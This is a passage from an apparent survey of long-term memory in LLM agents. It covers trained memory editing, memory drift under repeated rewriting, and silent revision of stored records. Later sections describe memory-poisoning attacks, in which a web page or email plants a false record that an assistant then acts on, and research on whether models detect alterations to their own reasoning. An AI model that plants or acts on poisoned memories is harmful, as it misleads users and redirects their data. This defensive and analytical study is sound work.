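In all these systems, a model follows written instructions about when and how to edit. An agent can instead learn this through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Agentic Memory* to train an agent called AgeMem. AgeMem can add, update and delete records in its store, retrieve records into its context, summarise parts of the context and filter out irrelevant messages.

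Each training run has three stages. The agent first encounters useful information in casual conversation and may save some of it. The scaffold then clears the context but keeps the store, and the agent receives distracting messages. Finally, the agent receives a question that requires the earlier information, which it can now get only from the store.

The reward combines scores for the answer, for managing the context and for managing the store, with penalties for problems such as exceeding the context limit. The agent tries each question several times, and the training method compares the reward $r$ for each attempt with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

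$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If four attempts earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their values of $A$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then applies each attempt's value to every action in that attempt. A useful early decision to save a fact gets credit for the final answer, but so does an unnecessary edit in the same attempt.

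Yu and colleagues counted how often two small models used the editing operations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the average number of calls per attempt.

| Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, before training | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Qwen3-4B, before training | Qwen3-4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.92 | 1.64 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Update | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
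| Delete | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Before training, the models almost never changed or removed what they had saved. They did so more often afterwards, but additions still far outnumbered edits. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models learned to recognize outdated records, because the reward includes points for meaningful updates and deletions. HotpotQA is also poor practice for this, since its facts don't change between the conversation and the question.

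Training raised the agent's average score across five benchmarks from 33.43 to 41.96 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.59 to 54.31 with Qwen3-4B. The best competing memory systems scored 37.14 and 45.74, respectively. Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B agent had the same tools but scored below both Mem0 and A-MEM, so access to editing commands wasn't enough for that model. Larger models may need less training to use these commands well.

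A memory system didn't always help. With Qwen3-4B, an agent without long-term memory averaged 43.97, while the graph version of Mem0 averaged 41.95. Four of the five benchmarks test tasks such as planning and acting in simulated environments, and none involves a user whose circumstances change over months. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the agent in long conversations and with real users. Work on trained memory managers has continued, for example in *Uni-Mem* (2026).

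### Rewriting in the background

OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, according to its post *Dreaming*. At first, ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue from the user, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes missed much of what users mentioned in passing and became outdated.

In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that draws on many past conversations to create and update memories. This version supplemented saved memories because it wasn't good enough to work alone. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new architecture that makes dreaming the basis of the whole memory system. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new system produces a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead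 of a list of separate facts. Users can review and correct the profile on a summary page.

Dreaming is a form of consolidation, since a model turns material from many conversations into new text. It also edits memory after the conversation that prompted the change. When Mara tells an agent like MemGPT that she has moved, the agent can confirm the new address in its reply, whereas a background process may update her profile later, when she isn't there to notice a misunderstanding.

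The process can revise a memory even if the user has said nothing new. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Without this edit, an assistant could keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home.

But the plan and the current date don't prove that the trip took place. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the new sentence would describe a trip that never happened. The old sentence was outdated, but it recorded a real plan. Unless a later conversation confirmed the trip, a more cautious edit would be "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026". Small changes like this can accumulate when a system repeatedly rewrites its own rewritten memories.

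### Where did Mara live in April?

The table shows what each way of editing preserves when Mara's move is stored. In the example, she says in March that she lives in Lyon and on 20 May that she has moved to Oslo, but she never says when she moved.

| Design | What the store contains after 20 May | Can it still answer "Where did she live in April?" |
|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | "Lives in Oslo" in the working context; the March and May messages in the database | Yes, if the agent searches the old messages |
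| Mem0, basic version | "Mara lives in Oslo" | No, unless the new record happens to mention Lyon |
| A-MEM | Notes from March and May, each with the original message and date; the March note may have a new description | Yes, if the agent retrieves both notes and compares their dates |
| Zep | "Mara lives in Lyon", ending on 20 May; "Mara lives in Oslo", starting on 20 May; both messages | Yes, from the dates on the facts |

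Zep gives the most direct answer, but it assumes that Mara moved on the day she sent her message. If she had moved in early April and mentioned it only in May, Zep would return the wrong city for most of April, with no sign that the date was uncertain. MemGPT and A-MEM would have to infer the answer from the messages, and in doing so could detect that the date of the move is missing.

A system may also store dates without using them in retrieval. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches. A question about April may therefore retrieve the Oslo fact and miss the Lyon fact. If Zep retrieves both, it gives the model their date ranges, and the model has to choose the right fact.

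In-place rewriting saves space in an always-loaded block, where space is limited, and a single current address is less likely to confuse the model than two addresses with dates. Under the ranking rule with a higher recency weight, the superseded Lyon fact pushed Mara's travel preference out of the context. In-place rewriting would have removed the Lyon fact, so it couldn't have displaced the preference. Supersession works well only if retrieval takes account of the mark on the old record.

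The main advantage of giving an outdated fact an end date instead of deleting it is that mistakes are easier to repair. Suppose Mara, who lives in Lyon, writes "I'm in Oslo until Friday", and a model wrongly concludes that she has moved there. Mem0 might delete her Lyon address, while Zep might give it an end date. Both assistants would then plan her next trip from the wrong city. In Zep, however, someone could find the message and restore the old address. In the basic version of Mem0, the address would no longer be among the stored memories, so the assistant would have to ask Mara again.

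A personal assistant should probably rewrite the short text that enters every context but keep dated facts and original messages in the store. Mara's current address would then be easy to use, and her April address would remain available. But if she wants the assistant to forget something, the operator has to delete it everywhere instead of marking it as superseded.

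## What repeated rewriting does to a memory

An assistant that keeps a short profile of its user may rewrite the same sentences dozens of times, usually working from the previous version. Small changes in wording can add up until the profile no longer matches what the user said. This is an example of memory drift, in which stored content gradually departs from the events or statements it came from.

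### Drift, forgetting and outdated facts

If the assistant has forgotten Mara's preference about flying, it can ask her again, but if the preference has drifted, the assistant finds a clear answer in the store and has no reason to ask. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) similarly distinguishes losing a good memory from reconstructing a bad one.

A fact can also go out of date without any change in its wording, as "Mara lives in Lyon" did when she moved. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal obsolescence and treats it as a separate failure. The original messages are enough to repair a drifted fact, but fixing an outdated one requires new information about the world.

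Catastrophic forgetting is a collapse in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks after it is trained on new ones. It happens because the new training changes weights that the earlier tasks relied on. Memory drift doesn't change the weights, and it can occur even when the tasks stay the same.

Lam and colleagues also apply "drift" to procedures and goals. An agent might learn a convoluted workaround for a simple operation, save it as a skill and never look for a better method.

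### How a mild preference becomes "never flies"

Their example of drift in a fact is a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several summaries, the record says that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Mara's remark about flying could harden in the same way:

| Version | Stored text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March | "Mara would rather not fly on short trips" | Nothing yet |
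| First rewrite | "Mara prefers not to fly" | The condition "on short trips" has gone |
| Second rewrite | "Mara avoids flying" | A preference has become a habit |
| Third rewrite | "Mara never flies" | A habit has become a rule without exceptions |

Each line is a plausible shortening of the line above it, so all three might pass a check that compares each new version only with the previous one. But if Mara asks in October for a two-week trip to Japan, the assistant may leave out every flight, although she has never objected to long flights.

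### The same experience, consolidated once or many times

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; not the HiMem group) describes the most detailed experiments on repeated rewriting. The researchers studied agents that turn past attempts at a task into written lessons and keep revising them. The tests included simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments, as well as ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles the researchers built themselves.

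In each puzzle, the model sees pairs of coloured grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles come from six families. The family determines which objects change, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and there are seven possible changes, such as recolouring or shifting. Because the researchers know the family of every puzzle, they can tell when the model merges lessons that don't belong together.

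The main comparison is between two ways of writing the memory. In the one-pass condition, the model receives all the past attempts and writes its lessons in a single update. In the streaming condition, it receives the same attempts in small batches and updates its lessons after each batch. Streaming is closer to real use, since a deployed agent can't wait for future experiences before updating its memory.

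For the best-known result, Zhang and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model these puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons from the one-pass condition, it still solved at least 18. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body of the paper and its figure show that the model still solved roughly that share.

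The gap shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Average accuracy was 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons, a difference of about 14 points instead of 42. They then extended the test to all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
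| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 of 33 result follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. But the selection can't explain why 11 puzzles became unsolvable, because a puzzle that the model solves half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unsolved ten times in a row. The first round barely changed the average, so the model must have solved the remaining 22 puzzles more reliably, about 83% of the time. The lessons helped the model solve some puzzles but kept it from solving others. Nine more rounds then lowered the average by almost 17 points.

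These figures also cast doubt on the 100% starting point. If the 33 puzzles include the original 19, and GPT-5.4 could solve those 19 every time, its average without memory would have been at least 79%. It was 58.5%, so the original perfect score probably involved some luck. The fall from 58.5% to 38.5% is a better estimate of the damage than the fall from 100% to 53%.

### Stronger models that manage their own memory

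The problem might be the fixed procedure for updating lessons rather than rewriting itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
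| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. The size of the decline is uncertain because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting level, so its memory still helped after 400 steps. For GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the benefit had disappeared by then.

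Seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, also fell from their best scores in at least one setting, although some barely declined when they used Claude Sonnet 5. Long inputs don't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 lost fewer than 4 points when the researchers padded the context window to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles.

### Which part of an update does the damage

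An update can harm a memory in several ways. The model may lose information when it first summarises an experience, existing lessons may bias how it interprets the next one, and rewording may degrade lessons that were already good. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, while changing what each update could do.

| What the update could do | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
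|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the existing ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewording any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%, so even the rewritten lessons were slightly better than nothing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning it while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points, which strongly supports the claim that rewording does harm. But when the model could only add lessons, hiding the existing ones raised accuracy by 20.0 points, so bias from earlier lessons appears to matter about as much. The benefit of hiding lessons depends on how often the model updates. With eight puzzles per update, it disappeared, and the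 model wrote so many near-duplicates that they eventually overflowed its context window.

The gap between 70.0% and 76.6% may exist because the solved puzzles in the table's last row include working code. When the researchers stored the solutions as prose instead, accuracy was 70.4%, practically the same as with lessons that the model had written without seeing earlier ones. Code may be more useful than prose to a model that has to write a program, in which case the gap has little to do with summarising.

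### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues also read the lessons and identified three mechanisms. One is wrong grouping, in which the model merges experiences that have no common structure. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single lesson, which was to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave it a new puzzle whose correct rule was to erase every object of one colour. The program it wrote without memory passed all ten tests, but the one it wrote with the lesson looked for a frame, hollowed out objects and failed all ten.

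The model can recognise the families if it has enough time. When it could keep solved puzzles unchanged, it collected examples of all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. A model that has to write a lesson after every eight puzzles must group them much earlier. Batches that mixed different kinds of task also produced worse lessons than batches of one kind, although mixing old and new tasks is a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting.

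A travel assistant could make the same mistake. If Mara books a hotel for her father, who can't climb stairs, a summary of all her bookings might say that Mara needs a room near a lift.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while showing it one puzzle, in which the largest object changes colour. The first version included the phrase "max size", but by the last version the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure. In the simulated housework, lessons about moving an object misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. The first rewrite of Mara's preference dropped the condition "on short trips".

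*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones to tasks the agent could already do, and errors accumulated as the agent added lessons. Narrowing the scope of a harmful lesson often repaired it, so a lesson can contain something useful but still need to state clearly when it applies.

The remaining mechanism is overfitting to a narrow range of experience. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. If Mara spent the autumn visiting a friend in Gothenburg, her assistant might conclude that she likes to travel on Friday evenings, when she chose that time only because of her friend's working hours.

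A memory's text deteriorated greatly during a long run of simulated housework. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good pieces of advice, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times using further successful examples. By the end, two of the 38 entries were identical, 22 mentioned a desk lamp, and none preserved the earlier observation that cooling an object is simpler than heating it. An agent using the memory completed 41 of 48 tasks at the start and 22 at the end, compared with 19 without memory. Because a weaker model did the rewriting, this run gives little evidence of how quickly GPT-5.4 would have damaged its own advice.

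Part of the harm occurs because models readily follow what is in memory. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for a better prompt for the puzzles, and accuracy with the damaged lessons rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt included an instruction to treat any lesson as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

### Plans that become facts

Most of these experiments concern advice on how to do a task. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined records about people, which are closer to what Mara's assistant stores. They compared 400 unedited records from two memory systems with the preceding conversations. About a fifth remained unsupported even after a search of the earlier conversation for evidence the record hadn't cited. Errors can therefore enter a memory the first time a model writes it.

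In one conversation, a woman named Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, but in the record she was actively building it. In another, Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The record combined these details into the false claim that he had been learning the violin for four months.

Liu and Zhao then followed records through repeated consolidation and measured drift in time, where the record changes when an event is said to happen, and drift in certainty, where it changes whether the event is described as planned, uncertain or real. The table gives the percentage of records affected.

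| Model | Time, at first writing | Time, by round 4 | Certainty, at first writing | Certainty, by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Rewriting may not account for all of these large increases. The records, the settings of the model writing them and the amount of cited evidence also differed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao describe the trend without claiming that rewriting caused it. A controlled study would follow the same records under the same settings. The streaming experiments with puzzles come closer to this, but they measure accuracy on tasks rather than errors in dates or plans.

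Liu and Zhao tested the effect on later answers by giving three models the same context with one record correct, distorted or missing. Distorting the record raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions whose answers the distortion changed. Removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only this record could answer. The researchers chose questions that depended on the record, so the results don't measure how often a bad record would cause errors in ordinary conversations. They do show that the models rarely departed from the record, even when it was distorted.

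Despite the similar numbers, a missing record is easier to recover from, because an assistant that notices the gap can ask the user. The researchers confirmed before the test that each model could recognise when a record was missing.

### Measuring drift by embedding distance

Lam and colleagues propose a formula for measuring drift. It compares the memory after $T$ updates, $M_T$, with a reference that represents the truth, $K_{\text{true}}$:

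$$\delta = 1 - \text{sim}(E(M_T),\ E(K_{\text{true}}))$$

$E$ turns a text into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. In practice, the reference would be a ledger of original observations that nobody can alter. A memory with the same embedding as the ledger has a drift of 0, and the value rises as the two embeddings become less similar.

The formula is easy to compute, but it can miss a reversal of meaning, because an embedding mostly captures a text's topic, and a reversal can leave the topic and nearly all the words unchanged. Suppose the ledger contains "Mara would rather not fly on short trips". The invented similarities below show how the measure could fail.

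| Stored text | Similarity to the ledger | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| "For brief journeys, Mara likes to stay on the ground" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Mara would rather fly on short trips" | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.10, the system would flag the accurate paraphrase and accept the sentence that says the opposite of what Mara said. The formula doesn't distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning, so the result depends entirely on the embedding model. Embedding models differ in how strongly they respond to "not", and a good one might separate these sentences better. Lam and colleagues call the measure a proxy and report no experiments with it.

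When the formula covers a whole store, one reversed sentence among hundreds of correct ones would hardly change the combined embedding. A proper update could also look like drift, because after Mara's move the ledger would contain both of her addresses while a correct profile would mention only Oslo.

A more direct test would check each part of a record against the original messages, including who did something, when, under what condition and with what certainty. Current models do this unreliably. When Liu and Zhao had three models decide whether to accept new records, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. More detailed checking sometimes led a model to reject valid records. Gemma's acceptance rate for valid records fell from 93.3% to 2.6% when it had to verify four additional true statements along with each one.

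### Can an agent just keep everything?

An agent could avoid the harm of rewriting by storing its experiences and never summarising them. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as a baseline that any system that turns experiences into lessons should have to beat. In the simulated housework, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with records of past attempts in its context window. Three systems that turned those attempts into lessons reached 57%, 69% and 75%. Each record was itself a summary of one attempt, but no model had merged or revised the records.

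Lessons sometimes work better than the baseline, which is records of past attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one system's lessons and at most 70% with the records.

The stronger objection is that experience keeps growing. In one of the padding tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. At that rate, about 1,600 puzzles would fill a context window of a million tokens, and an assistant in daily use would eventually fill it too. Zhang and colleagues accept that accumulating episodes won't work in the long term, because there would be too many and because an agent needs general knowledge to handle new combinations of circumstances. If Mara asks about a ferry to Denmark, the agent can answer directly from a general statement that she prefers surface travel for short distances, but not from a record of a train booking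 to Paris.

However, the objection applies mainly to the context window, since the store can keep the originals alongside a shorter summary. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent revises its notes and guidance but leaves the recorded history intact, so it can re-examine an earlier conclusion. The originals still have to be searchable, and Ding and colleagues warn in their survey that consolidation can drop the names and dates that later searches need.

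Useful knowledge can also survive repeated consolidation. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a lesson about using a desk lamp through this process in the same simulated housework. The lesson gained support from new examples and remained usable, while details of individual episodes faded. This is one selected case from one run, so it doesn't show how often useful knowledge survives.

Better training may reduce the damage. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to prefer updates that cover the new information, preserve the old and add nothing unsupported. Compared with the best rival system for each type of error, it reduced omissions by 40.1%, corruption of existing memories by 79.1% and invented content by 50.0%. This supports the view that the damage comes from today's models rather than from consolidation itself.

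Even a large improvement only slows drift if the model keeps rewriting its own output. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of corrupting a particular record. The record then has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of being intact after 20 rewrites. Reducing the risk per rewrite by 79.1% raises that chance to about 66%, but it falls to about 12% after 100 rewrites. If the model instead writes each new summary from the original records, an error in one summary doesn't automatically pass into the next.

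### When to consolidate

The evidence on timing is clearest against rewriting an agent's lessons after every experience. In the repeated runs of the puzzle stream, accuracy after 400 puzzles was 43.2% when GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after each puzzle, 47.8% after every eight and 59.0% after every 32. Larger batches mean fewer rewrites and help the model recognise which experiences belong together.

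Letting the model decide whether to consolidate gave no consistent benefit in those runs. Compared with compulsory updates, accuracy was higher when the model saw one puzzle at a time (49.0%), but lower with batches of eight (39.8%) and 32 (55.4%). In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of a self-managed memory came from the solved puzzles kept in it. The written lessons alone were no better than no memory.

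Other systems decide when to update memory based on the content of the experience. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), LycheeMemory V2 waits until a conversation reaches a natural boundary in meaning, while RecMem waits until related observations recur. Recurrence seems the better signal for a preference, since a single remark gives a model nothing to generalise from. A background process such as ChatGPT's dreaming is well suited to waiting because it doesn't have to finish while the user is there.

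A system can also check consolidated text before it replaces the original records. Anand and colleagues' MEMOIR, the system that scores retrieved records for usefulness, replaces a group of records only if the merged text is short enough and passes two quality thresholds. If the checking model gives an unclear answer, MEMOIR keeps the originals. That is a sensible default, but the high acceptance rates for unsupported records suggest that a check by another model can't substitute for keeping the originals.

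By September, Mara's assistant has one remark about flying and two trips as evidence, so it should keep the remark in her own words. After a dozen trips, it might write "Mara usually takes the train when the journey is under six hours" and link to the messages and bookings that support it. When it next updates the sentence, it should go back to those messages and bookings.

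## Silent revision: changes that the agent or its users cannot see

A silent revision changes what later decisions will draw on without leaving a trace that a given party can consult. A trace is anything that shows the change happened, such as a log entry, an earlier version or a notice. For example, if a consolidation step turned Mara's remark into "never flies", she would probably find out only from an odd travel plan, and her assistant wouldn't find out at all.

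The definition of silent revision has to specify who cannot see the change, because some parties may see an edit that others can't. In Anthropic's hosted service, for example, an operator can look up the old version of an overwritten memory. An agent that later loads the file receives only the current text, and the user may not have access to either version.

Memory drift can be a silent revision even if no one intended it. So can an omission, such as a scaffold failing to load the agent's self-description when it resumes a session. This changes what the agent draws on without altering any record.

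### Who makes the change and who can see it

The table shows what each party can usually see in a product without special protections.

| Who makes the change | Example | Mara | The assistant, in a later session | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, by consolidating its records | It drops "on short trips" from her preference | Sees the new wording if she can open the store | Sees only the new wording | Can compare versions if the store keeps them |
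| A provider's background process | It updates her profile overnight | Sees the current profile, but often not what changed | Sees only the new profile | Can look it up if the provider shares its logs |
| The operator, by correcting a record | A developer replaces "short trips" with "trips under 500 km" | Sees nothing unless the operator tells her | Sees only the new wording | Sees the change and the reason for it |
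| An outsider | A web page causes the assistant to store a false preference | Sees what looks like an ordinary record | Sees what looks like an ordinary record | Sees that the assistant saved a record, but not that an outsider caused it |

In the outsider's case, a complete log may still mislead, because it lists the assistant as the record's author. There may also be a trace that no one reads. OpenAI designed its background process for hundreds of millions of users, far too many for its staff to review every edit.

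### Four hard cases

When ChatGPT's background process rewrites a planned trip to Singapore in the past tense, the user can read the new sentence in her memory summary. But the summary displays only the current wording, so the change is silent if she has forgotten the old wording and can't open a history of edits. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the system also revises things it has inferred, which makes the record harder to audit. The change of tense is usually harmless, but if the trip never took place, the new sentence would be false and the edit would be just as hard to notice.

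Deleting an entry while a summary of it survives is almost the reverse of silent revision, because the user sees a change that hasn't fully happened. According to OpenAI's help page, to remove a piece of information from ChatGPT, a user must delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, and also remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, library files and connected apps. If Mara deletes only the entry about Lyon, the assistant can still get her old address from the summary. No silent revision has occurred at that point, since the assistant still draws on the same information, but one may occur later if the system rebuilds the summary without telling her.

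Records of a change can also expire. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, after which even its staff may be unable to tell that a memory was deleted.

An operator's well-meant correction can also be a silent revision. Suppose a developer notices that "short trips" is ambiguous and changes it to "trips under 500 km" in Mara's record. The developer logs the edit, but neither Mara nor the assistant can read the log. If Mara had meant short stays, the assistant might now offer her a flight for a weekend in Berlin, which is more than 800 km from Oslo.

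The new ranking rule of 7 September is the hardest case because every record stayed the same. It still counts as a silent revision because it changed which records reached the decision about Gothenburg, though a definition limited to stored text would miss it. The developer can find the change in the code history, but Mara can't.

The definition has to exclude some updates, or every software change would count as a silent revision. Replacing the embedding model can count because it affects retrieval. Replacing the base model doesn't count, even if Mara can't see the change, because it alters how the assistant responds to the same records.

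### Could the agent detect a coherent edit?

A coherent edit is one that leaves no contradiction in the store and whose content could well have been genuine. There is a simple argument that an agent can't detect such an edit from memory alone:

- In any one call, the model has only its fixed weights and the context window.
- Retrieved text usually carries no history of its edits.
- The agent's other evidence about its past, such as older episodes, sits in the same store, where the same editor could change it.

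Suppose Mara said in March that she would rather not fly on short trips, and someone has since changed the record and the episode to say that she would rather fly. Compare this with a world in which she really did say that she would rather fly. If the edit is coherent, the scaffold assembles the same context $x$ in both worlds. The model's response depends only on $x$ and the weights $\theta$, so the probability that it raises an alarm is also the same:

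$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{edited}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{genuine}) = p_\theta(\text{alarm} \mid x)$$

If the assistant became suspicious in 30% of the edited cases, it would also become suspicious in 30% of the genuine ones, because the two contexts are identical. A more capable model couldn't tell them apart either. The assistant could still judge whether a record is plausible. It should be suspicious of a record saying that Mara wants her passport details sent to an unknown address, however well that record fits the rest of the store. The argument therefore applies only to edits that seem plausible.

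An agent can remove the evidence of an edit by rewriting its own notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note in its own words. The note reads like one of the agent's own harmless memories, and a check of its text finds nothing wrong. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with people who remember a claim but forget where they heard it. An agent can similarly recall an outsider's claim as its own experience.

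### Calendars, users and consistency checks

Agents can check some memories against other sources. For example, a travel assistant with access to Mara's calendar and email might find an electricity bill from Oslo that contradicts a record that she lives in Lyon. This works well for facts that leave evidence elsewhere, but little outside Mara's own messages may show how she feels about flying. The assistant also has no reason to check a record that seems plausible.

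Outside evidence also has to be independent of the edit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an outsider who emails an assistant a false claim that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later sends the user's message there. If the assistant had checked the stored address against the inbox, it would have found the same false email. A contacts directory maintained by the employer would be a better check.

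Users can also contradict a false memory. If the assistant told Mara, "I chose a flight because you prefer to fly on short trips," she could correct it immediately because she knows what she said. If it just proposed a flight, she might assume the train was full. Her correction could also hide the original problem. A system like Mem0 might treat it as a change of mind, delete the altered record and store the right preference. The assistant would then plan her next trip correctly, but its current memories would no longer show that someone had altered the record.

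Automatic consistency checks catch less careful edits. Lam and colleagues propose a framework that checks a new memory for contradictions before consolidating it. The check misses edits that are consistent with the other memories, and it can also reject a true update. For example, "Mara lives in Oslo" would fail if the store still contained her Lyon address. The paper describes the framework but does not test it experimentally.

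The check is much stronger if it uses a ledger of original messages that the editor can't alter, because the agent then has evidence about its past outside the store the editor controls. Dates and older versions stored next to a record also help, but only if they are better protected than the record itself. Silent revisions may therefore be detectable, but detecting a careful one requires evidence that the editor can't alter.

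### Do models notice when someone changes their past?

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers alter an agent's stored memories and measure whether the agent notices. The closest experiments alter a model's earlier messages, its reasoning or the text it is writing.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as one between indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions that it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text that favoured one of the options and presented it as the model's own. This text was a piece of reasoning, the start of an answer or a complete earlier answer. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

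Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preference, depending on the type, and never flagged unaltered text. It sometimes returned to its usual answer without reporting a change, or reported a change but followed the inserted text anyway. When the insertion was an invented earlier answer, the case most like a false memory, it returned to its own preference without flagging the insertion in 28% of trials, and flagged the insertion but followed it in another 4%.

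Detection depends heavily on prompting. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, but warnings also caused false alarms. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced turns in longer conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

These results probably overestimate how well an agent would detect a false memory about its user. A model's taste in games comes from its weights, which the researchers didn't change, so the model had independent evidence to compare with the inserted answer. The weights contain nothing about Mara's dislike of flying. The models also relied on accidental cues, such as writing style and leftover formatting tags, which a short stored fact may not have.

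In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the written reasoning of four open models and warned them in advance that this might have happened. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at identifying the altered cases, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they look for general oddities and have no special knowledge of their own thinking.

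Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and asked them to identify it. Accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% when the change was an irrelevant inserted step, but was in the low single digits when a step was reworded or missing. In a memory store, a reworded preference would be harder to find than an irrelevant added entry.

Models often fail to report that their text was changed, even when the change is absurd. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing answers. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. The models often invented an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke. One model found "rowboat" in its answer and apologised as if the mistake were its own.

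Cetoli also found that the models' next-word predictions became less certain after a substitution, so the change affected the models even when they didn't mention it. The test covered only models small enough to run on one graphics card, but it adds a reason to be cautious about asking an agent to explain a strange memory, since the agent may produce a plausible story about why it wrote that memory.

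In most of these experiments, the change was detectable in principle because the altered text contained an oddity or conflicted with the model's tendencies. The models still missed many of these changes. An edit may therefore go unnoticed even if it isn't perfectly coherent.

### When an unseen edit is legitimate

Some edits should be invisible to the agent. If Mara asks her assistant to forget her address in Lyon, a notice saying "Mara's address in Lyon was deleted" would leave part of that information in its context. The same applies to a password the assistant saved by mistake, or to a friend's medical details that Mara mentioned in passing. When an operator removes a record planted by an outsider, quoting the record in a warning would put it back in the model's context.

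Corrections can also be too trivial to report. Reporting every fixed typo and merged duplicate would leave less room in the agent's context for useful records, and users would soon stop reading the reports.

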